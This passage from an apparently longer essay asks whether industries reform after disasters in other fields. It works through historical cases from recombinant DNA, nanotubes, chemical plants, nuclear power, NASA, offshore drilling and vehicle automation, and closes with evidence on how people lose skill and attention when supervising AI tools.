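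In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a form that could enter *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, rang Berg to object that if the bacteria escaped and spread, they might carry a tumour virus into people. Berg put the experiment off.

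As the technique became easier, more biologists began to worry. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They acknowledged that the danger was a matter of judgement, since hardly anyone had tested it. As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause.

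About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to lift the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed on four levels of precautions, matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. The lowest level required only ordinary good practice, such as wearing a laboratory coat and not sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth. The highest required airlocks, showers and treatment of everything that left the laboratory. Experiments with DNA from warm-blooded animals required the second-highest level, because the DNA might contain hidden viruses able to infect people.

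The meeting's more original idea was to make the organisms themselves safer. Sydney Brenner, a Cambridge biologist, pressed for bacteria too weakened to survive outside the laboratory, so that safety would not depend entirely on people following the rules. Chemical engineers had accepted a similar principle when they began to design plants to allow for human error. On the last evening, lawyers told the participants how a court might treat a scientist whose experiment had hurt somebody, and by several accounts this helped persuade doubters.

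The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned the agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976 and began to relax them within three years. Specialists in infectious disease had concluded in 1977 that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become capable of causing an epidemic. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin then did a version of the feared experiment in a high-security laboratory, putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposing mice to the bacteria. They found the altered bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. By the early 1980s most recombinant DNA experiments needed few or no special precautions.

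### Was Asilomar unnecessary?

James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the whole effort as a mistake. The restrictions hindered some research, and they were imperfect because they treated a gene differently according to how it was made. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to work at Porton Down, a British military laboratory, because it could not get access to a secure enough laboratory at home. Its rivals at Genentech built the insulin gene from chemicals, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way, and succeeded first.

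Defenders can point out that nobody knew in 1974 what Rowe and Martin would find. The pause lasted less than a year, and the later rules let most work continue while people tested the danger. Berg argued in 2008 that scientists had won the public's trust by raising the problem themselves. The strength of this argument depends on how easily the rules could be relaxed. If Congress had written the 1976 precautions into a statute, as several members wanted, removing them might have taken much longer.

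The recombinant DNA case is good evidence that a field can reform without an accident of its own, but poor evidence that one field learns from another's disaster. Biologists took the idea of containment from laboratories that handled dangerous germs and tumour viruses. Staff in such laboratories had caught infections for decades, and in 1973 smallpox escaped from one in London and killed two people. But the 1974 letter based its argument on what recombinant DNA molecules might do, not on any accident. The two fields were also closely related, and many of the biologists had worked in those laboratories.

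Fields sometimes reform before their own first major accident, as nuclear engineers and biologists both did. Neither group was persuaded mainly by a particular disaster in another field.

### Nanotubes and asbestos

Carbon nanotubes are tiny cylinders of carbon atoms that manufacturers add to plastics and batteries to make them stronger or better at conducting electricity. Some closely resemble asbestos fibres under a microscope. Asbestos has killed far more people than any single industrial accident, mostly through diseases that appear decades after people inhale it.

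Nanotubes resemble asbestos fibres in shape, and that shape is a large part of what makes asbestos dangerous. Immune cells normally swallow dust particles and clear them away, but a cell cannot close around a stiff fibre much longer than itself. The fibre stays where it is and the surrounding tissue remains inflamed, sometimes until cancer develops. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that factories and laboratories treat nanotubes as hazardous until more was known.

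In May 2008, Craig Poland and colleagues published a direct test in *Nature Nanotechnology* of whether nanotubes cause harm like that of asbestos. They injected long nanotubes, short or tangled nanotubes, long or short asbestos fibres, or ordinary carbon particles into the abdomens of mice. The lining of the abdomen resembles the one around the lungs, where asbestos causes mesothelioma, a nearly always fatal cancer. Within a week, the long nanotubes had produced inflammation and scar-like lumps similar to those from long asbestos fibres, but the short and tangled nanotubes had not.

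The researchers called this a pilot study. The mice had not inhaled the nanotubes, so the experiment could not show whether enough nanotubes would reach the lining of a worker's lungs. It was also too short to show whether the mice would develop cancer, although a Japanese team reported mesothelioma that year in mice bred to be prone to tumours.

Regulators responded to nanotubes fairly quickly. In October 2008 the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told manufacturers that it might treat nanotubes as new chemicals, which would require them to notify the agency before production. In 2010 it issued rules for two nanotube products, calling for gloves and respirators. Britain's Health and Safety Executive advised a high level of precaution in 2009. In 2013 the U.S. National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) recommended a limit of one microgram of nanotubes per cubic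 metre of air, about the smallest amount that inspectors could measure reliably.

Companies disagreed on how careful to be. Before NIOSH settled on its limit, the German chemical company Bayer had set itself a limit of 50 micrograms of dust per cubic metre, and the Belgian maker Nanocyl had chosen 2.5, a twentieth as much. The NIOSH limit was only a recommendation, and it is hard to know how many small companies and university laboratories follow it.

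Of the five cases, the nanotube case comes closest to learning from another field's disaster. The lesson came from another industry, nobody was known to have died from nanotubes at the time, and the studies and official advice discuss asbestos by name. Toft and Reynolds would also call this common-mode isomorphism, since the two industries handle fibres of a similar shape. The main reservation is that asbestos was a slow catastrophe spread over many workplaces, not a single accident.

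Toxicologists knew from asbestos which experiment to do, but regulators then relied heavily on results from nanotubes. NIOSH worked out its limit from lung damage in rats and mice exposed to nanotubes, not from deaths among asbestos workers. A manager can dismiss a comparison with another industry more easily than a test on their own product.

Some scientists think the comparison with asbestos has gone too far. When a campaign group put all carbon nanotubes on a list of chemicals that companies should replace, Bengt Fadeel and Kostas Kostarelos replied in 2020 that nanotubes vary too much to count as one substance. The 2008 experiment supports them, because only the long nanotubes behaved like asbestos. In 2014, the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed one kind as possibly causing cancer and found too little evidence to classify the others. Those who favour precaution can answer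 that a factory often doesn't know how long its airborne fibres are, and that wearing a respirator is a small burden compared with developing mesothelioma. Both sides could accept the advice to make short or tangled nanotubes wherever they are suitable.

### Bhopal comes home to West Virginia

Methyl isocyanate, a gas used to make pesticides, escaped from a plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company that also made the gas at Institute, West Virginia, so Americans had unusually good reason to ask whether the same thing could happen to them. Union Carbide stopped production at Institute, improved the safety equipment and restarted in May 1985. During the shutdown, the EPA disclosed that the Institute plant had leaked the gas 28 times in five years.

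On 11 August 1985 a different mixture of chemicals escaped from the plant at Institute. Nobody died, but about 135 people went to hospital. The leak made it much harder to argue that Bhopal was a problem of Indian management or regulation.

Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986. The law requires companies to tell local officials which hazardous chemicals they keep and to report dangerous leaks immediately. Local committees must plan for emergencies. Larger manufacturers must also report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release each year, and the EPA publishes the figures.

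The last requirement had little to do with sudden disasters like Bhopal. Unions and environmental groups had been campaigning for a "right to know" since the 1970s, and New Jersey and several cities already had such laws. The accident gave campaigners a chance to get their existing proposal enacted, as had happened with the American drug law of 1938. Bhopal was clearly a cause, and Institute probably helped by showing that the danger also existed in the United States, though it is impossible to say whether Congress would have passed the same law without Institute.

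Manufacturers complained that publishing the number of pounds released would frighten people without telling them anything about their risk. The criticism was reasonable, since a ton of a mild irritant looks worse on such a list than a pound of something deadly. But the figures seem to have embarrassed companies into action. In 1988, before the EPA had published the first national figures, Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 per cent. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by almost half over the following decade, though some of the fall may have come from changes in how companies counted. The fall is also weak evidence about the chance of another Bhopal. The emergency plans are more relevant to that risk, but their quality varied a great deal between towns.

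The American chemical industry had also already had a major disaster in 1947, when a cargo of ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded in the port of Texas City and killed nearly 600 people. The 1986 law is best seen as a case of one country learning from an accident in the same industry abroad, partly because of a scare at home.

### Sweden's filters

Sweden had six reactors in operation when the Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979. A government commission reviewed the accident's implications for Swedish reactors, and a year later Swedes voted on the future of nuclear power in a referendum. The Barsebäck plant caused particular concern because it was about 20 kilometres across the water from Copenhagen.

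Engineers worried that if a damaged reactor core kept heating the containment, steam and gas would build up until the building cracked and radioactive material escaped. Operators could prevent this by letting some of the gas out, but that would also release radioactive material. A filtered vent lets the gas out through a filter that traps most of the iodine and caesium. It opens when the pressure reaches a set level and bursts a disc.

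The Swedish government made a filter a condition of running Barsebäck, and by 1985 the plant had one, a concrete tower holding some 10,000 cubic metres of gravel on which the steam would condense. In February 1986, two months before Chernobyl, the government required vents at all the other plants by the end of 1988. Those used a cheaper and more compact design that bubbled the gas through water. The aim was to limit the release of caesium to about a thousandth of the amount in a reactor the size of Barsebäck's.

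Critics elsewhere thought the vents were a poor use of money because a severe accident was very unlikely and the containment at Three Mile Island had held. They also worried that somebody might open a vent by mistake. No Swedish reactor has needed its filter, so there is no direct evidence of what the country gained. The case for the vents is that they work without an operator in the first hours of an accident and cost little compared with contaminating farmland or a capital city. Other countries, including Japan, fitted similar vents after Fukushima.

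After Three Mile Island, Sweden prepared for containment failure, even though the containment there had held. Research on near misses recommends drawing broader lessons like this, but people seldom do. It was easier for Sweden because the lesson came from within the same industry. Swedish engineers ran reactors much like the American ones and already accepted that a core could melt.

### What the early reforms had in common

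In each case, someone could describe a specific way things could go wrong and a way to guard against it. Nuclear fuel melts when the water around it drains away, so engineers designed reactors to keep the fuel covered and put a building around them. Bacteria might escape from a laboratory, so researchers used strains that die outside it. General lessons about leadership or attention to bad news played almost no part, although writers on disasters often consider them the most widely applicable.

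The people asking for caution usually wanted the technology to succeed. Teller and Berg were among the leaders of their fields, so their colleagues could not easily dismiss them as ignorant or hostile. The chemical law was the exception, because much of the pressure for it came from outside the industry.

It also helped when one organisation could make everyone comply. The AEC owned the early reactors, the National Institutes of Health funded much of the DNA research, and the Swedish government could close a plant. No organisation had that power over nanotube makers worldwide, which may be why their safety limits differed so much.

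Finally, the precautions let people keep working. The 17-mile radius and the early DNA guidelines were too strict, but they were relaxed once engineers had an alternative and biologists had some data. Relaxing a rule can also be a mistake, as reviewers discovered about containment in 1966. But a field is more likely to accept an early precaution if it expects to be able to revise it.

These five cases were chosen because they led to reform, so they cannot show how often early reform happens or whether these features caused it. A sample made up only of accidents has the same weakness. The cases are evidence that a field need not wait for its own disaster, but much weaker evidence that another field's disaster is enough to bring about reform.

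| Case | Did the source disaster happen in another field? | Did reform come before the field's own major accident? | Do documents link the disaster to the reform? | Did the change last and plausibly reduce risk? | Main prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Only for the boiler code | Yes | Only for the boiler code | Yes, chiefly through containment | Theory, and knowledge of what radiation does |
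| Recombinant DNA | No | Yes | No disaster to link | Yes in a relaxed form; the reduction is doubtful | Biologists' own reasoning about risk |
| Carbon nanotubes | Yes, though asbestos was a slow disaster | Yes | Yes | Probably, but compliance is uncertain | Asbestos, then tests on nanotubes |
| US right-to-know law | No, same industry | No, because of Texas City in 1947 | Yes | Yes for reporting; unclear for major accidents | Bhopal, an existing campaign and the leak at Institute |
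| Swedish reactor vents | No, same industry | Yes for Sweden | Yes | Yes, though no accident has tested them | Three Mile Island and public concern |

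## Warnings that were available and did not prevent the accident

Teller and Berg could describe a danger clearly and do something about it. Before the accidents at Three Mile Island, on the shuttle Columbia, on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and at Fukushima, people had also described the danger, sometimes in detail, but nobody did enough about it. Official inquiries traced who had known what.

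A warning can fail at four points. It may not reach the people who need it, or they may judge it irrelevant. They may accept it but not pay for the changes, or they may make the changes and then let them weaken over time.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at Three Mile Island opened, as designed, to lower the pressure in the reactor, and then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. They also saw the water rising in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, and feared the whole system was filling up. They cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, which left much of the core uncovered. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that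 the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency supply alone.

The same sequence had begun 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A relief valve stuck open, the pressure fell while the water in the pressuriser rose, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency water supply. But the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so the incident had no serious consequences.

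Three people recognised the danger. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memo that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. In January 1978 an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned electricity company, analysed the problem and sent the results to the manufacturer, which took nine months to reply. Neither Babcock & Wilcox nor the NRC told the companies running the reactors what their operators should do.

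A letter to Three Mile Island might still have gone astray. The staff who screened reports from other plants had no nuclear background, and their summaries could take months to reach the right person. The training department held one two-hour class a year on what had happened elsewhere. The plant's own relief valve had stuck open a year before the accident, and the company responded by installing the light that later misled the operators.

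The Davis-Besse warning needed almost no adapting, because it involved the same kind of valve, the same manufacturer and the same mistake. It did not prevent the accident because nobody passed it on. After the accident, American nuclear companies set up a peer-review body, partly to share reports of this kind.

### Columbia and the lessons of Challenger

After NASA lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office that would be independent of the shuttle programme and have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created an office that July. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the head of the office did not have that authority, and safety staff elsewhere in NASA still got their funding from the programmes they were checking. Government auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, but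 NASA still had it when Columbia was lost.

Other reforms did take effect. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how NASA began to track faults over time, included engineers at every level of launch review, brought astronauts into management and hired more safety staff. Then its budget fell while it had a new schedule to meet for the International Space Station. NASA cut the safety staff again and gave more of their work to contractors.

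People inside and outside NASA noticed safety problems in the shuttle programme. In 1999, after several close calls, a review team warned that the programme was using past success to justify taking more risk. In 2002, a task force reported that NASA had no truly independent safety group able to stop a launch.

After the Challenger accident, NASA never gave its safety staff independent funding, and it let many of the reforms it did make erode. Vaughan also found that before the Columbia board reported, many people at NASA saw no parallel between the two accidents because they thought the reforms had made it a different agency. This distancing was unusual because it was from their own organisation's earlier accident.

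### NASA and the Navy's submarines

In August 2002 NASA also began to study SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping seawater out of submarines and helping them recover from flooding. The Navy had started SUBSAFE in June 1963, two months after the nuclear submarine Thresher sank on a deep test dive with 129 people on board. Under SUBSAFE, one office sets the technical requirements, another checks that everyone has met them, and the managers responsible for cost and schedule cannot waive them on their own.

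In an interim report dated 20 December 2002, four weeks before Columbia took off, NASA (2002) suggested that it might set up its own "separately funded, independent safety compliance organization". It added that the suggestion was not "meant to imply inadequacy of current NASA safety processes".

No agency could have created such an organisation in four weeks, so the study is poor evidence that NASA ignored another field. It is better evidence that NASA did not lack knowledge, because the Navy's example supported advice that the investigators of NASA's own earlier accident had given it 16 years before.

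NASA's team found that the Navy taught the Challenger accident in its safety training, while NASA had no formal training based on it. Between 1996 and 2003, the Navy's nuclear propulsion branch taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 people. That branch had never had a reactor accident, so this is a promising example of one field learning from another's disaster before having its own. But training people doesn't necessarily change how they work, and nuclear power as a whole had already had Chernobyl.

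The evidence of change is somewhat better for SUBSAFE, which had problems of its own by the mid-1980s. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), Sullivan told Congress that people had become complacent and were starting to treat the program's standards as goals. The Navy had ordered a review in 1984 and created an independent audit office in September 1985, four months before the Challenger accident. The loss of the shuttle "added impetus", in Sullivan's words, to a reform that the Navy had already started because of its own findings.

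SUBSAFE has a strong record. According to Sullivan, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by 2003, but it lost only the USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men. Better designs probably explain part of the improvement. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board groups Scorpion with Thresher, which can give the impression that SUBSAFE failed to protect her, but Sullivan and NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs the programme, say she was not SUBSAFE-certified.

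Sullivan added that the programme would not have prevented Scorpion's loss. That is harder to accept, because NAVSEA gives the cause as unknown and the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Scorpion VI (SSN-589)* calls it "a mystery". The Navy can fairly say that it had never lost a certified submarine, but it cannot rule out that certification could have saved Scorpion.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 workers. The crew had just tested the cement at the bottom of the well by reducing the pressure above it. Pressure kept rebuilding in the drill pipe, a sign that the well was leaking, but they accepted another explanation. They then continued replacing heavy drilling mud with seawater, although the weight of the mud was holding back the oil and gas.

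The oldest relevant warning was Piper Alpha. Afterwards, Britain required the operator of every offshore platform to produce a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the platform was safe enough. The American regulator considered requiring companies to have safety management plans, but left them voluntary for most of the next two decades. When it proposed a limited requirement in 2009, BP and other companies objected, citing the industry's good safety statistics. The national commission that President Obama appointed to investigate the spill blamed industry resistance and political appointees for the delay.

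BP also had its own accident at Texas City to learn from. It set up an independent safety panel afterwards, which examined its five American refineries, and the company promised to do better and introduced a new management system. But the panel's job did not include drilling. The commission found that BP had no adequate way to assess the risks of late changes to its plans for the Macondo well. On the day of the explosion, managers from BP and from Transocean, which owned the rig, were on board partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury, the measure that BP's own engineers had warned against after Grangemouth.

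The Montara blowout was much more similar to the Deepwater Horizon accident. In August 2009 a well off north-western Australia began leaking oil and gas. The leak lasted more than ten weeks, but nobody died. The operator had relied on cement at the bottom of the well without testing it properly, and had left out one of the planned backup barriers. The Australian inquiry finished its report in June 2010, two months after the Deepwater Horizon exploded, and the government published it that November. Before the explosion, drillers elsewhere could have read about the leak in the news, but not a full account of its causes.

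Montara also casts doubt on whether the safety cases introduced after Piper Alpha would have prevented the Macondo blowout. Australia had adopted safety cases for its offshore platforms in the 1990s and still had a blowout at Montara. A safety case might have helped at Macondo, but it would not have guaranteed that anyone tested the cement properly or understood the test.

The most specific warning came from Transocean. In December 2009, the crew on one of its North Sea rigs had completed a successful pressure test and were replacing mud with seawater when a barrier failed and gas came up the well. They managed to close the well. Transocean prepared a presentation about the incident and sent an advisory to its North Sea rigs, but the commission found no sign that either had reached the Deepwater Horizon. The company later argued that the incident was irrelevant because it involved a different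 barrier and a different stage of work. The commission called these differences largely cosmetic.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid. A tsunami of about 14 metres then flooded its emergency generators and electrical equipment, much of which was in basements. Three reactor cores melted. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had planned for a wave of about six metres.

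Other nuclear plants had already flooded. In December 1999 a storm drove water over the dykes at Blayais, on an estuary in south-west France. The water entered the buildings of two reactors and disabled some of their emergency pumps. The fuel was unharmed, and France reassessed the flood defences of all its nuclear plants. Five years later, the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded seawater pumps at Kalpakkam in southern India, where the operators shut the reactor down safely.

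It is hard to say exactly what kept Japan from applying the lesson of the Blayais flood. Japan had no programme comparable to France's for protecting its plants from flooding, possibly because a storm on a French estuary seemed unlike anything on the Japanese coast. But a storm and a tsunami can both flood a basement and stop the generator in it.

In 2006 the Japanese regulator and its technical advisers set up a study group on flooding, partly because of what had happened at Kalpakkam in India. TEPCO told the group that a 14-metre tsunami could cut off all power at one of Fukushima's reactors. Japan's parliamentary commission on the accident later concluded that both TEPCO and the regulator had known of this danger since 2006.

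In 2008 TEPCO's engineers applied a government earthquake forecast to the site and calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. A sea wall would have taken about four years to build and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Senior managers asked a civil engineering society to study the method of calculation, and built nothing in the meantime. TEPCO reported the 15.7-metre estimate to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

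Another warning originated outside nuclear power. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for explosions or fires that could destroy large areas of a site, partly by planning how to keep the fuel cool. Japan's regulator learned of these measures but did not pass them on to the companies. The parliamentary commission thought the measures might have prevented the accident if TEPCO had adopted them.

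### Where the warnings stopped

| Accident | Warning | Source | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Davis-Besse and the engineers' memoranda | Same field | Did not arrive |
| Columbia | Challenger | Same field | Independent safety funding never came; other reforms eroded |
| Columbia | Navy submarine programme | Another field | Still under study |
| Deepwater Horizon | Piper Alpha | Same field | Industry judged new rules unnecessary |
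| Deepwater Horizon | Texas City | Oil refining, same company | Did not fully reach drilling |
| Deepwater Horizon | Montara | Same field | Full findings came too late |
| Deepwater Horizon | North Sea near miss | Same field | Did not arrive; later judged irrelevant |
| Fukushima | Blayais | Same field | Probably judged irrelevant |
| Fukushima | Kalpakkam | Same field | Accepted but not funded |
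| Fukushima | American precautions after 2001 | Terrorism, through American nuclear regulation | Did not arrive |

Seven of the ten warnings came from the same field as the accident, so the difficulty of translating lessons between fields cannot explain most of these failures. If a manufacturer can fail to get a memorandum about a valve to its own customers, an account of a fire in one industry is unlikely to reach people in another unless someone has the job of delivering it.

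The table is much weaker evidence about how well lessons cross between fields. Only three of the warnings came even partly from another field, and one arrived too late to test. Investigators also tend to look for precedents in their own field, so they may have missed relevant warnings from others.

The cases also weaken the view that fields reform after their own disasters. Three Mile Island was the first major accident in American commercial nuclear power, but the other accidents followed earlier disasters in the same fields, namely Challenger at NASA, Piper Alpha in the offshore industry and Chernobyl in nuclear power. A field's own disaster may be enough to start a reform but not to sustain it or spread it to other countries.

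The remedy depends on why the warning did not prevent the accident. A better system for sharing reports might have helped at Three Mile Island and on the Deepwater Horizon. It would have done little at Fukushima after 2008, because TEPCO's managers already had a tsunami calculation for their own plant and did not spend the money to act on it. NASA needed a safety budget that the shuttle programme did not control.

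### Warnings that came to nothing

Perrow complains that investigators study only the systems that failed. The same problem applies to warnings, because inquiries rarely count the ones that people ignored without harm. Vaughan points out that O-ring damage and foam strikes did not look like clear signs of danger at the time. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less damage or none, and the shuttle had many other faults. When NASA found a problem that plainly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, it stopped flights until the problem was fixed.

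Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 serious warnings in ten years and ten of them are followed by accidents. Investigators would find that someone had predicted each accident. But when the regulator received each warning, there was only a 1 per cent chance that an accident would follow.

That does not justify ignoring all 1,000, because the right response also depends on costs. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island estimated that the accident would cost $1 billion to $1.9 billion if the owners could repair the plant. Removing a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 billion is worth up to $10 million, and a letter telling operators not to cut the emergency water would have cost almost nothing. A sea wall is a harder case. The Fukushima accident has cost well over $100 billion, so a $500 million wall would have been worth building if it removed a chance of more than one in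 200 of a loss that size. TEPCO's managers could not know the eventual cost, but they could have made a rough estimate.

People can also attend to only so many warnings at once. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident at Three Mile Island, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. An industry that sends every warning to everyone could create the same problem on a larger scale, so somebody has to decide which warnings matter and will sometimes be wrong.

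Some of the warnings are harder to dismiss as hindsight because people had quantified them beforehand. A 1974 government study of reactor risks found that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks the NRC concentrated on, and could do the same damage. Using the study's figures, the President's Commission calculated that an accident like Three Mile Island "should have been expected" within the 400 reactor-years that American plants had already run. TEPCO's figure of 15.7 metres also came before the tsunami, but Japanese judges have disagreed about what it meant. A Tokyo court held four former TEPCO executives liable in 2022 for failing to act, and a higher court overturned the ruling in 2025 because it did not think they could have foreseen the tsunami.

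Warnings that people heed are also easy to overlook. The Tokai nuclear plant is on the same coast as Fukushima, further south. After the local government published a new tsunami estimate in 2007, the plant's owner raised the wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. The 2011 tsunami was about 5.4 metres high there. Workers had not finished sealing the wall, so water got in and stopped a pump that cooled one of the three emergency generators. The other two generators kept running, and the operators shut the reactor down safely.

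## Earlier automation failures and how far they apply to AI

Every industry that hands work to computers faces some of the same difficulties, whereas a sea wall that is too low is a problem for one stretch of coast. People who supervise a reliable machine lose the skill and attention they would need to take over when it fails. Software with a good record in one system can hurt people in another. A company that hides part of an accident can do itself more damage than the accident did. Several industries have learned these lessons from their own accidents, often after someone had warned them.

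### Supervising a machine that rarely fails

By the early 1980s, computers controlled many industrial processes, while operators watched the displays and took over when something went wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why this arrangement works badly. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has only watched for years becomes inexperienced again, and may not know whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy adjustment. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal running.

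Attention is also hard to sustain. Bainbridge, a psychologist, cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Checking the computer's decisions is harder still, because the company installed it to make them faster or better than a person could.

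Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the most operator training, because it gives people the least practice. Operators could run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, since a computer that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide the fault until operators can no longer control it.

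Air France flight 447 had almost all of these problems. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude, while the captain was resting. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. Less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

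French investigators found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed readings there. The failure was also hard to recognize, because the stall warning stopped when the measured airspeed became so low that the computers rejected it, and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. Crews on other flights had lost their airspeed readings in the same way and landed safely.

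Aviation was well informed about the problems of automation. Bainbridge took some examples from the flight deck and cited a 1980 paper on cockpit automation by Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry. But the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration did not formally encourage airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often until 2013, thirty years after Bainbridge had suggested much the same for plant operators. *The ironies of automation*, a review from about the same time, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

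### From cockpits to cars

Google's engineers discovered the problem for themselves. Around 2013 Google lent employees cars that could drive themselves on freeways, on condition that the person behind the wheel kept watching the road. Cameras in the cars recorded people putting on make-up, using their phones and, in one case, sleeping. Google gave up on cars that hand control back to a driver, and its project, which later became Waymo, set out to build cars that needed no driver.

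Other companies sold cars that could steer and brake but needed constant supervision. In May 2016 Stephen Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and two colleagues published an article in a leading computing magazine that applied aviation's experience to these cars. Drivers are in a worse position than pilots because they may have only a second or two to recover, while the crew of flight 447 had minutes. The same month, a man in Williston, Florida, died when his Tesla, with Autopilot engaged, drove into the side of a truck.

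After investigating the Williston crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that six carmakers find better ways to detect inattentive drivers. Most replied with plans, but Tesla had not replied by early 2020. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen their checks on drivers' attention.

Uber, which was not among the six companies, relied on the same kind of supervision for its test cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and each time it did not use her earlier positions,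 so it never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard if doing so would only make a crash less severe. The company had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. The only remaining safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

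The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but described such distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which means failing to check a machine properly, usually because it rarely goes wrong. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Researchers had already found automation complacency in industrial control, air traffic control, aviation and shipping.

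Uber had removed some of the protection against complacency. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each car from two people to one so it could run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but Uber rarely looked at the recordings, even though it had already caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phones. When testing resumed that December, Uber went back to two operators and added a camera system that raises an alert if the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB's chairman said every company testing automated vehicles on public roads should study the crash, according to AZPM's *Safety agency says distracted driver caused fatal Uber autonomous test vehicle crash*.

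### People who supervise AI

An AI agent carries out long tasks by using other software, such as a web browser or a company's database. *AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay on a practitioner's blog, describes the usual arrangement as agents doing the work while a person monitors them and steps in if something goes wrong. If Bainbridge's argument applies here, supervisors should lose skill and approve more without looking, and do so faster as the agents improve.

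The best evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had begun using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients. A few months after it arrived, the rate was 22.4 per cent among patients they examined without it. The researchers did not assign doctors at random, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

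Bainbridge also worried about later generations of operators, who would never have done the work by hand. Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, asked 52 software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming tool and gave half of them an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 50 per cent on a test of what they had learned, against 67 per cent for the others. The experiment was randomised but short, so it provides little evidence about engineers who use AI for years.

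The evidence on attention is more mixed. In February 2026 Anthropic published figures on how people use its coding agent. New users let it work without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the most experienced did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may have been supervising more sensibly, by watching for trouble instead of approving each step. The figures do not show how many serious mistakes either group missed.

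### Software that was safe somewhere else

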